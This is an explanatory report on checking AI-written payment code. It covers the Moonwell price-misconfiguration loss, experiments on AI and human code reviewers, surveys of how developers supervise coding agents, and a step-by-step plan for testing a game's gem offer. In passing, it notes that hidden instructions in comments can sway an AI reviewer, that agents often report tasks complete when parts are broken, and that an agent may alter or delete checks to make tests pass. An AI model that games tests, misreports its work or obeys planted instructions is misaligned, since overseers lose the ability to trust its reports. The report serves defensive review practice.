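Moonwell is a lending service for cryptocurrency. Users deposit one currency as security for a loan in another. If the deposit's reported value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit in return.

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell switched on new price settings. One of the currencies it accepts, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of another currency, ether. The software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get roughly $2,200. The new setting left out the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12.

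Automated traders immediately began repaying small amounts of debt and taking deposits worth far more. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, they took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the true price. Moonwell also had $1.78 million in loans that borrowers' deposits no longer covered. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that 181 users were affected and that a compensation plan still needed a vote.

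Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit, but this did little good. The traders continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

The public record shows that a human contributor submitted the faulty code behind the $1.78M loss at Moonwell, a DeFi protocol, and that a label on the change lists Claude as co-author. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, commented on the change, people approved it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's community were in favour. This supports a narrower claim than the many reports that blamed AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author of the faulty code.

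The label doesn't show who wrote the faulty price setting or what instructions Claude received. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous and strongly worded account, doesn't include the price calculation in its list of Claude's contributions, yet it concludes that "the AI made the error". That conclusion is an inference, as is the suggestion that a human working alone would have noticed the strange price. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

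Moonwell had also lost about $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November 2025 to other pricing failures, and none of these reports connects those losses to AI. The company's trouble with checking prices therefore seems to have started before this change.

Rekt credits Claude with, among other things, a test that the price was above zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Nobody had written a test for whether the price was plausible, and Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy considers that the real failure, whoever wrote the code. The price was 99.9% too low, so holding large price drops until a person confirms them, as suggested earlier for game shops, would have caught it.

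### Which payment tasks AI does reliably

Agents using current leading models are probably reliable at the routine parts of connecting a shop to a payment provider, such as setting up products and prices, building a checkout page, verifying webhooks and moving to a newer version of the provider's software. The provider documents the rules for these tasks, and a test purchase shows whether the basic payment process works. The agent needs access to the provider's test system and should have to complete a purchase there before it reports success.

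Reliable work of this kind can still need review. In the earlier example, reviewing the code that grants purchases saved more than it cost unless the chance of a harmful error was below 0.375%. Even one harmful error in 100 changes would be more than twice that rate. None of these benchmarks is large enough, or close enough to a real game, to show that agents' error rates are that low.

Agents are less dependable with rules that most programmers would consider too obvious to write down, such as rejecting negative quantities or not letting players set their own balance. Newer models may well do better than the ones Tenzai and DryRun tested, since these rules are the same in nearly every shop and a model can learn them from other people's code.

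Better models will help less with rules that are specific to one business. An agent can't work out from general skill whether a player who gets a refund should qualify for the first-purchase bonus again, or how far a gem pack's price may fall in a sale. It can only ask or guess, and nobody notices the guess until the money has moved. For a payment change, the designer should therefore answer these questions in the instruction and tell the agent to list any others before it writes code.

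## How much human and AI reviewers catch

Even when the designer answers every question in advance, the agent can get the code wrong, and the studio then needs a reviewer to notice. The earlier examples assumed that both human and AI reviewers catch 50% of harmful errors, which is d in the expected-loss rule. In tests on one set of difficult errors, AI reviewers caught between 22% and 55%. Recent studies of people who review AI-written code mostly record what reviewers believe and do rather than how many errors they catch, so the 50% for human reviewers remains an assumption.

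### Three AI reviewers and 90 patches

In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang gave three Anthropic models 90 patches to review (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*). AI agents had written the patches, which are code changes meant to fix reported problems, for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Every patch passed the normal tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. By a stricter standard, based mostly on stronger tests, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

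Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, but they could not see the stronger tests or look up the official repair.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review, in cents |
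|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% / 53% / 55% | 6% / 6% / 6% | 4.4 / 9.5 / 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 40% / 51% | 6% / 9% / 9% | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 36% / 49% | 6% / 20% / 11% | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 |

The wrong patches had already passed a set of tests, so these figures measure what review catches beyond testing, which is the value of d that a studio needs. On the purchase code from the earlier example, Opus at medium effort would save about $850 per change (2% × 53% × $80,000) and cost less than ten cents. Even if it caught only a tenth as many errors in payment code as in Django, the saving would be far larger than the cost.

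The effort setting matters more than you would expect from its price. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong. Opus barely improved beyond medium effort, while the two smaller models caught clearly more at high than at medium.

Because most changes are correct, even the low false-alarm rate in the table produces more false alarms than caught errors. Among 100 changes to the purchase code, two would contain a harmful error. Opus would catch about one of them and wrongly reject about six good changes. Programmers who find that most objections are mistaken may stop reading them carefully. However, 18 of the 27 false alarms in the experiment pointed to a real defect that the official repair also had.

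Other researchers have found more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five language models often misclassified correct code as failing its requirements. Shen and colleagues may have avoided this by telling their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional fault.

### What the AI reviewers missed

Some of the errors may not have been real, because the stronger tests come from the official repair and sometimes check behaviour that the bug report never requested. An AI model later classified the patches and found that the report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases and did not require it in 32. At medium effort, Opus caught five of the six and 15 of the 32. Six patches are too few to prove much, but the difference fits the earlier advice to write a game's refund and pricing rules into the instruction,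 so that a reviewer can check the code against them.

Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have considered it outside the scope of the bug report. A studio that looks only at the verdict would miss these comments, so for payment changes it should send any comment about money, refunds or repeated requests to a person, even when the AI reviewer approves. That would produce more false alarms, but payment changes are few enough for somebody to read the flagged comments.

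In reviews that rejected a patch, Haiku, the cheapest of the three models, reported missing functionality only once, compared with nine times for Opus and ten for Sonnet. The refund trick in the gem offer relies on this kind of fault, because the code to handle refunded purchases is missing.

Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review on every set of changes. Their conclusion that no setting was a strong safeguard is unfavorable to that product. They filed their plan for the Opus tests publicly before running them, though they corrected 11 of the 90 labels afterwards. The same hypotheses held up with the original labels. The bigger limitation for a studio is that Django is open-source web software, and the experiment included no game payment code.

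### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own code for granting gems may miss mistakes because the same training underlies both steps. For example, it may write code that confirms a payment and adds the gems without recording the purchase token, a flaw common in online tutorials, and then fail to flag it in review. It may also misread an ambiguous instruction the same way both times.

The Django experiment offers some support for this worry. Given only the bug reports, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines changed in the official repairs, excluding lines already in the reports, so it had probably seen many of the repairs in training. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches when its memory of the official repair seemed to decide the verdict, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have approved patches that resembled the repair it remembered without checking them properly. Harder bugs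 could also explain the difference, and Opus itself judged when memory had decided the verdict.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers from different companies. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Of the errors found by at least one reviewer, both reviewers found 52% when they were the same model and 41% when they were different models.

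Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Using a different model was not enough on its own, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. In earlier research, Song found that a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

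These results call for caution because the paper has one author and all the models are now old. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and he describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

In the Django results, adding a second AI reviewer caught only a few more wrong patches. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 and Haiku at high effort caught 27. Together they caught 34, but they would have caught about 42 if their misses had been unrelated. Both are Claude models, so they may miss the same kinds of mistakes. Some patches are also hard for any reviewer, and the disputed tests would also make their misses overlap. Running the same reviewer again seems to add even less. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it reached the same verdict every time.

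Public records of real software can't yet show how much of the overlap comes from shared training. They usually don't identify which models wrote and reviewed a change or which defects it contained (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). For now, using a strong model from a different developer as the reviewer is a cheap precaution, but it won't help when the missing fact appears nowhere in the code or the instruction, because then every model lacks it.

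### What people catch

Fagan's figure of up to 80% came from formal inspections with meetings and checklists, so it is weak evidence of how much a colleague catches when reading a web page between other tasks. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* cites a much less favourable account from Microsoft, according to which reviews there rarely caught deep errors of logic and mainly helped people share knowledge and keep code maintainable.

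Two experiments tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed edits, some labelled as human work and some as AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was complex, according to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, parts of which were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled parts but gave them the same scrutiny. A warning label is therefore unlikely to help reviewers catch many more faults, but keeping each payment change small and simple might.

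Reviewers say they treat AI-written code quite differently from human-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking them the same questions about human and AI work. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
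| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block a change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The reviewers' distrust of tests is reasonable when the same agent wrote the tests and the code. But for finding some payment faults, a reviewer's reasoning is a weak substitute for a test. To find a double grant by reading the code, a person has to imagine two requests arriving together and trace both through the database, whereas a test can send both requests at once.

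Of the practitioners who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5% said the agent lacked knowledge of the wider project or its business rules, and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. These answers describe what people intend to do, and the experiment with 385 developers suggests they may act differently. People who say they distrust AI-written code may still accept a wrong edit as readily as if a colleague had written it.

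Field data conflict too. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked public projects on GitHub. The share of agent-written changes merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written changes. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they grew used to agents. Both can be true if more changes now get a review but each review is less thorough. In 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who directed the agent, and some of the results reverse depending on whether that counts as independent review.

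A studio can decide whether to pay for human review without knowing exactly what share of errors it catches. The $150 human review of the purchase code pays for itself if it catches at least 9.4% of harmful errors, as calculated earlier. If an AI reviewer has already removed 53% of the errors, the human reviewer has to catch about 20% of the rest. That seems achievable, but the remaining errors are probably harder to catch.

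The studio can test its human reviewers by planting 20 faults in copies of old payment changes and mixing the copies in with normal reviews. The faults should be ones that its tests and AI reviewer miss, and the copies must be impossible to merge. If the reviewers catch eight, their true catch rate for such faults is probably between 22% and 61%, which is just enough to justify the review.

### A survey of 203 developers

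Reviewers can only catch faults they look for, and many of the actions agents take leave no trace in the code. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how they supervise both the code and the agents' actions. The users were recruited in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research panel Prolific. About 64% lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

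The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Ratings of 4 or 5 were most common for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular kinds of work.

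Half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, 63% required a warning or approval before risky actions, and 53% restricted what agents could access. Only 21% relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code, and 12% relied on another AI tool. So for many of them, the person directing the agent is probably the only one reviewing its code.

Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully did not reliably check the agents' actions. About half of the developers said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Among everyone else it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type most often approved this way was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36% of all respondents), and the least common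 was reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). An approval of the first type might let an agent call a payment provider's live system. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show each edited line beside the old version, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and edits to live settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine and propose that agents show a similar preview before they act.

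Developers who were aware of danger did not review agents' actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

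Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half also admitted they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 41% often saw an agent report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

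Developers usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and much less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Nearly two-thirds wanted agents to stop and ask before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Before granting more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59% wanted tighter limits, a clearer view of what the agent was doing, or an easy way to undo it. One developer would allow much more independence if agents could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

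The developers reported on themselves, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the LinkedIn and referral responses that had passed their first checks, mostly because people had finished too quickly. This may have removed some honest answers. Quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless, so the 61% is not a rate of mistakes.

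### The case for ending human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that human review of routine changes is now redundant. He says agents can find defects, enforce a team's standards and explain the code to colleagues more cheaply than people can. He also argues that a person who must approve everything an agent writes will slow the team down and soon approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives the team false confidence. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and that people step in when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high.

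Compulsory approval probably often becomes a formality. In a survey of 203 developers, half admitted to approving code they did not fully understand, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with agents.

But weak human review does not make AI review adequate. Part of Monperrus's evidence is that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench. However, Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of the solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests failed the stronger tests used in the Django experiment, and their best AI reviewer approved 45% of the wrong patches. Monperrus also claims that human review adds less and less as agents improve. Confirming this requires testing people and agents on the same known defects, which he lists among the research still to be done.

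Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes that several different reviewers must all agree. Song's mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors, so agreement between two models would leave many faults undetected. Attackers can also hide instructions in comments or other text to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a change, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. Payment code is an obvious target because a successful attacker gets free goods or money.

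He does not propose removing people from high-risk changes, or from regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility. Most changes to how a game charges players or grants purchases would at least be high-risk, so even under the most direct argument against human review, a person would stay in charge of them.

### The case for a person on every change

Many practitioners hold the opposite view. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit discussions and had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then mapped the causes and effects people described. The map records what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as a set of claims to test.

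Supporters of universal review argue that somebody has to answer for the code, and an AI reviewer can't take responsibility for a wrong charge or explain months later why the code treats refunds as it does. Review also teaches people how the system works. If nobody reads the code, the team gradually loses the ability to repair it and to judge later changes. That knowledge matters a great deal when a live payment fault is losing money every minute.

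Universal review also avoids having to predict which changes are dangerous, so reviewers read a one-line price edit like any other.

A signature does not show that anyone read the code. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day and 60 changes arrive. Each gets five minutes, even if it only changes the colour of a hat. If only six changes can affect money and the reviewer reads just those, each can have 50 minutes. Practitioners in the sample repeatedly said that a heavier load led to skimming and then to tired, less motivated reviewers. The results from Vercel and Meta's RADAR give little sign that reading low-risk changes prevents many failures when those changes have been carefully selected, though neither was a randomised test.

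A studio can get some of the same benefits by naming a person who answers for each part of the game, and by having colleagues read a sample of routine changes to stay familiar with the code. The argument for human sign-off is much stronger for payment changes, because few people can explain that code and the studio needs one of them quickly when it fails. The person who signs should be able to say what happens if the same purchase arrives twice. Otherwise, signing makes them accountable but doesn't help them catch a fault in how the code handles duplicate purchases.

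### Review in proportion to risk

A middle option is for a team to focus its reviewers' time where an error would do the most harm. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that requiring human approval only for important changes should shorten delays, while requiring it for every change should lengthen them. The earlier comparison of the store banner and the purchase code also supports limiting approval to important changes.

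Its weakness is that a change sorted into the wrong group may get no human attention. The survey of 203 developers suggests that individuals should not do this sorting as they go. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards, and those who worked on the most dangerous systems were no more careful about approving actions. A rule that applies to everyone has to set which risks trigger the heavier checks.

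A person who did not direct the agent should read any change that can alter a price, a charge, a grant, a refund or the behaviour of something players have paid for, however small the edit and whatever the AI reviewer decided. An AI review costs so little that the studio can run one first, preferably with a strong model from a different developer, and give the person its comments as well as its verdict. Both reviewers may still miss a fault. At Moonwell, the wrong price went live despite an AI review and human approval.

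## Checking a change to in-game payments, step by step

Suppose the designer's double-gem weekend applies to the $4.99 pack. A player's first purchase of the pack on Saturday or Sunday brings 1,000 gems instead of 500. The game sells through Google Play and Apple's App Store, and an agent will write the code. The change needs the heavy level of checking because it alters what the server grants for a payment. The steps below are in the order a team would take them, and the first three come before the agent writes anything.

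### Write down what should happen to the money

Benchi, the payments adviser at Stripe, spends the first fifteen minutes of a review on the business alone, asking what should happen to the money and what must never happen to it. He leaves the code until later because reading it first biases him.

The designer can answer the same two questions with somebody who knows the stores' purchase rules. Google's billing guide is a good source of awkward situations, each of which needs a decision.

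| Situation | Decision for this offer |
|---|---|
| A player gets a refund and buys the pack again | 500 gems, because the bonus is for the first purchase ever |
| A player buys three packs in one transaction | 2,000 gems: 500 for each pack and one bonus |
| A player orders on Sunday and pays in cash on Tuesday | 1,000 gems on Tuesday, because the shop promised the bonus on Sunday |
| A player redeems a promotional code for a free pack | 500 gems, and the next purchase can still earn the bonus |
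| A player gets a refund after spending the gems | The studio deducts all 1,000 gems, even if the balance falls below zero |

Other answers would be reasonable too. The team could instead let the agent choose and review its choices afterwards. That is quicker, but the reviewer then has to work out from the code which choices were decisions and which were guesses. By writing the table first, the team can spot the refund trick before there is any code to correct.

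The table can still leave out a situation or contain conflicting decisions. Suppose a player orders the pack on an Android phone on Saturday, intending to pay cash, then buys it by card on an iPad on Sunday. The shop offered 1,000 gems both times, but a player can have only one first purchase. The designer could avoid the conflict by hiding the offer while a payment is pending.

### Turn the decisions into invariants

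A programmer then rewrites the most important decisions as invariants, which a program can check without knowing what the player did. Here are two in Python. Each returns "true" if its rule holds.

```python
def one_grant_per_purchase(purchases, grants):
    completed = sorted(p.token for p in purchases if p.completed)
    granted = sorted(g.token for g in grants)
    return completed == granted

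def one_bonus_per_player(grants):
    players = [g.player for g in grants if g.bonus_gems > 0]
    return len(players) == len(set(players))
```

The first rule compares the store's list of purchase tokens with the studio's. The store's list contains every completed purchase, including any that the store later refunded, and the studio's list contains every grant. The lists differ if a player paid and got nothing, if the server granted a purchase twice, or if it granted one that was still pending. The program should run this rule after the server has finished processing purchases, because a player who has just paid may not have received the gems yet.

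The second rule lists the players who received a bonus. A `set` removes repeated names, so it is shorter than the list if anyone appears twice. The studio keeps the record of a grant after a refund, so the rule also catches the refund trick.

The second rule would hold even if the code never gave anyone a bonus, so the team also needs an ordinary test in which a new player buys the pack and receives 1,000 gems. Neither rule covers the player's balance. Both would hold even if the code recorded one grant but added the gems twice, so a third rule should compare each balance with the recorded grants, rewards and spending.

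The database can enforce part of this. The idempotent grant described earlier accepts each purchase token only once, but a player can still get the bonus twice. If a player buys on a phone and an iPad at the same moment, the two purchases have different tokens, and both requests may find that the player hasn't had the bonus yet. A second table that accepts each combination of player and offer only once prevents this, as long as the server saves the entry in the same database transaction as the gems.

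### Limit what the agent can edit and run

For this change, the agent needs access to the shop screen, the function that calculates the grant, the settings for this offer, and a test database of invented players. It has no reason to edit the invariants, the settings that control automatic tests, or the prices of other packs.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for the payment-card industry, published its *AI Principles* in September 2025. They recommend giving an AI system its own credentials, with no more access than the task needs. If the agent uses a developer's password, the log can't show which of them did what, and the studio can't block the agent without also blocking the developer. The council also recommends logging the agent's actions, along with its prompts and reasoning where possible, and making one named person responsible for those actions.

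The team can block the agent from protected files completely or let it ask for permission. A complete block is safer but holds up the work when the agent has a good reason to edit a protected file. Asking for permission is more flexible, but Wu and colleagues found that people who get many requests tend to approve them without looking closely.

Limits by file also miss code that the shop shares with the rest of the game. The function that returns the current time may be far from the shop's code, and an edit there could make the weekend end on the wrong day. The tests therefore have to cover what the shop does, whichever files the agent changed.

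### Test the awkward sequences

The agent can write most of the tests, but the expected results should come from the designer's decisions. If the agent works them out from its own code, the tests will pass even where the code is wrong.

| What the test does | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Sends the same purchase to the server twice at the same moment | 1,000 gems, once |
| Cuts the connection after the store takes the payment | The gems arrive when the player next opens the game |
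| Completes a cash payment two days after the offer ends | Nothing before the payment, then 1,000 gems |
| Refunds the first purchase and buys again | 500 gems for the second purchase |
| Buys on one device and opens the game on another | The same balance on both |
| Submits a purchase that fails the studio's fraud checks | No gems, and an immediate refund |

In the last case, Google asks studios to refund the purchase explicitly. If the server did nothing, Google would return the money automatically after three days, but it couldn't tell whether the studio had rejected the purchase or its server had been too slow.

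A table like this covers only the situations somebody listed. To find others, the team can test random sequences of events, a method called property-based testing. A program imitates the store, runs the real server code through about 20 random events in a row, and checks the invariants along the way. The events can include a purchase, a delayed cash payment, a repeated notice, a late notice, a lost connection, a server crash, a refund and the player reopening the game.

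If all eight events are equally likely, about 3.5% of 20-event sequences contain a purchase, a refund and another purchase in a row, so 100 sequences have about a 97% chance of including the refund trick at least once. A computer can run thousands overnight. When a sequence breaks a rule, the program removes events one at a time for as long as the failure remains, so that a developer has to understand three events instead of 20.

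Random sequences can also expose mistakes in the invariants. Suppose a player pays, loses the connection, and gets a refund before the server grants anything. The server should give the player nothing, but the first invariant fails because a completed purchase has no grant. The code is correct, so the invariant needs an exception for this case.

The method depends on how well the imitation store matches the real one. If the agent wrote the imitation and assumed that notices always arrive in order, no sequence will include a notice that arrives out of order. Running events one after another also misses faults that occur only when two requests arrive at once, so the team has to add simultaneous requests.

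### Run the rules on every build

These tests should run on every build, meaning each time the team assembles a new version of the software, because a later change may break the offer or the code it depends on. Benchi describes teams that divide the work between agents. One coordinates, a second writes the code, and a third, the verifier, checks whether the result handles money the way the business wants.

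He gives three example rules in code:

- Never retry a card after a refusal that will not change, such as one for an expired card.
- Never hold a customer's money without an order behind it.
- For payment methods that take time, handle the result when it arrives.

A team can have the verifier load such rules as instructions and examine the code while the other agent is still working, or it can add them to its automatic tests, which reject any build that breaks a rule. A verifier can notice problems that are hard to express as a formula, but it may reach different verdicts on the same code. An automatic test gives the same answer every time but checks only what its author wrote it to check. Benchi says the teams getting the most value use both.

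His examples also show that a written rule can miss faults. The second check passes if the payment record contains any order number, even one that matches no order. The third checks only that the software has signed up to receive two kinds of notice, so code that ignores those notices would still pass. Each rule therefore needs a test that triggers the event and checks where the money went. Benchi gives no figures for how many faults verifiers find.

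For the gem offer, the verifier would run the invariants and compare the code with the designer's table. Benchi's first rule matters less because the app stores handle the cards. The third applies directly to cash payments that complete after the weekend.

A separate verifier is less likely to repeat the first agent's misreading of the offer. But a passing result means little if either the verifier or the agent writing the code can change the rules. In the refund example above, an agent told to make every test pass might change the server so that it sends gems to a player who has already been refunded, or it might delete the rule. A person has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong.

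That person also has to decide whether a rule should change when the studio's plans change. If the marketing team wants to offer the bonus again at the game's anniversary, the rule of one bonus per player will block the build. The delay is useful because someone must then choose whether every player qualifies again or only those who have never had a bonus. In Benchi's arrangement, agents enforce the rules and a person is responsible for "what correct means". A studio can make one person responsible for each rule, probably the designer for the terms of the offer and the payment programmer for how purchases work.

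### Review the rules and tests as well as the code

AI and human reviewers both miss faults, so one of each should review the offer. The human reviewer should understand payments and should not be the person who directed the agent.

She reads the rules first. If the designer forgot about purchases of three packs, the code and tests may agree and both be wrong. Benchi warns that a reviewer who starts with the code is likely to check whether it does what it seems meant to do.

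Next, the reviewer checks the tests. A simple way to do this is to break the code on purpose, for example by removing the table that prevents a second bonus, and run the tests again. If they still pass, they don't test for a second bonus. An agent can make dozens of small breaks like this in a separate copy of the code and list the ones that did not make any test fail.

When she reads the code, she can concentrate on what the tests do not cover. She might look for an unexplained way to grant gems, or for private data in the server's log. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) suggests looking for both kinds of problem. It also describes code review as tiring and most effective on small amounts of code, in applications the reviewer knows. The agent should therefore submit the offer separately from other work on the shop.

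This step fails if the reviewer treats passed tests as proof, or if the studio's only payment expert also wrote the rules. In the second case, an outside specialist could spend an hour checking the designer's table, which is much shorter than the code.

### Make test purchases

The tests so far have used an imitation of the store, but test purchases go through the real one. The stores let developers buy items through special accounts without paying. The team should use these accounts to test buying the pack, buying it a second time, closing the game during a purchase, and buying it again after a refund. Each tester needs a new game account for the first purchase, because an old account may already have used its bonus.

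Test purchases reveal faults in the connection between systems. The pack's name may differ by one letter between the store and the server, or the store may send its notices to an old address. The banner may show 1,000 gems while the purchase screen still shows 500.

Test purchases are weak at finding rare faults. If an error affects 2% of purchases, six test purchases have only an 11% chance of showing it. The test system may also have different settings from the live one, so after release to staff accounts, somebody should buy the pack with a real card and then refund it. The team should remove the test accounts before players get the offer, because anyone who found a forgotten one could use it to get free gems. PCI DSS also requires this for systems it covers.

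### Release in stages

In this illustrative example, a shop handles 20,000 purchases a day, and a fault grants a $5 pack twice in 2% of them. If the studio releases the code to everyone, 400 purchases go wrong and it loses $2,000 a day, counting each extra pack at full price. If it releases the code to 1% of players, who make about 200 purchases a day, it loses about $20 a day.

The chance that an error with probability p occurs at least once in n purchases is

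1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and 200 purchases, this is about 98%. If the error affects only 0.1% of purchases, it is about 18%.

| Share of players with the new code | Purchases a day | Daily loss at 2% | Chance of at least one error in a day at 2% | Daily loss at 0.1% | Chance of at least one error in a day at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | $20 | 98% | $1 | 18% |
| 10% | 2,000 | $200 | Almost 100% | $10 | 86% |
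| 100% | 20,000 | $2,000 | Almost 100% | $100 | Almost 100% |

A day at 1% can therefore reveal a common fault while exposing few purchases to it, but will probably miss a rare one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 0.1% error at least once, the studio needs about 3,000 purchases, which takes 15 days at the 1% stage or a day and a half at 10%.

These chances are lower if the fault is in the gem offer's bonus itself. If one purchase in ten is a player's first, the 200 purchases include only about 20 bonuses, and the chance that a 2% fault appears among them falls to 33%. Players seldom report extra gems, so the studio also has to check the invariants on the live purchases during each stage.

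A weekend offer is also too short to roll out gradually. The studio could run the same offer in one small country a week earlier and extend it to more players on Saturday only if the records match. It should choose who gets the offer by account, so that a player sees the same offer on every device and a repeated request reaches the same version of the code.

A spending cap limits faults that grow. If the studio expects to give out 20 bonuses a day in the first stage, or 10,000 bonus gems, it might set the cap at 20,000. The 2% fault would stay far below the cap, but a trick that players share would soon reach it. When the cap is reached, the system can close the offer automatically or alert a person. Closing it automatically disappoints honest players if the offer reached the cap only because it was popular. In a small stage, that is usually better than waiting for a person who may be asleep.

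The off switch should remove the offer from the shop while the server continues to deliver gems to players who have already paid. If it also stops delivery, players whose payments are still in progress will be charged and receive nothing. The team should test the switch before the weekend.

An AI system can watch the totals and operate the switch. In its *AI Principles*, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts that AI may take protective action without prior approval during an attack, for example by isolating a system or slowing its traffic. It also warns that attackers might deliberately trigger such a response to shut down a service. The AI system could be allowed to close the gem offer on its own, with a person deciding when to reopen it.

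### Reconcile every day

There is about an 82% chance that the 0.1% fault won't appear during a day at the 1% stage. After full release, it gives away 20 packs a day, worth $100, or $36,500 a year. An alarm on total sales or gems probably wouldn't detect it, because these totals normally vary by much more than 0.1% from day to day. Reconciliation compares the store's record of each purchase with the studio's record of each grant, so it can find all 20 the next morning.

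Some faults also arise only after the staged release has finished. A bank may reverse a payment weeks later, staff may add gems by hand, or a change to other code may break the offer.

| Mismatch | Likely cause | What the studio can do |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase with no grant | The server failed or missed a notice | Deliver the gems and tell the player |
| A grant with no purchase | A forged receipt, or gems that staff added | Find out which before removing anything |
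| One purchase with two grants | The server handled a repeated request twice | Close the offer and look for other cases |
| A refund, but the player still has the gems | The server missed the refund | Apply the designer's decision on refunds |
| Matching records, but too many gems in the account | The code added gems without recording them | Go through the account's history |

Google's list gives the reason for each refund or reversed payment. Once a studio finds a case, Google suggests checking the list more often so that the studio can recover gems before the player spends them.

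The program that reconciles the records should use the designer's table to work out how many gems each player was owed. If it uses the game's function instead, a mistake in that function will appear on both sides and the records will still match. For the same reason, the list of purchases must come from the store.

Reconciliation produces false alarms when the two systems end their day at different times. A purchase at 11:59 pm may be in Saturday's records at the store and Sunday's at the studio, so the program should check for a match on either side of midnight before it reports a problem. Otherwise the list of reported problems fills with harmless entries and people stop reading it. One person should be responsible for clearing the list each day.

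Daily reconciliation can't replace the staged release because it comes too late to prevent the first day's losses. It also can't detect a paid item that doesn't work as described, as in *MapleStory: Idle RPG*.

### What card-security rules require

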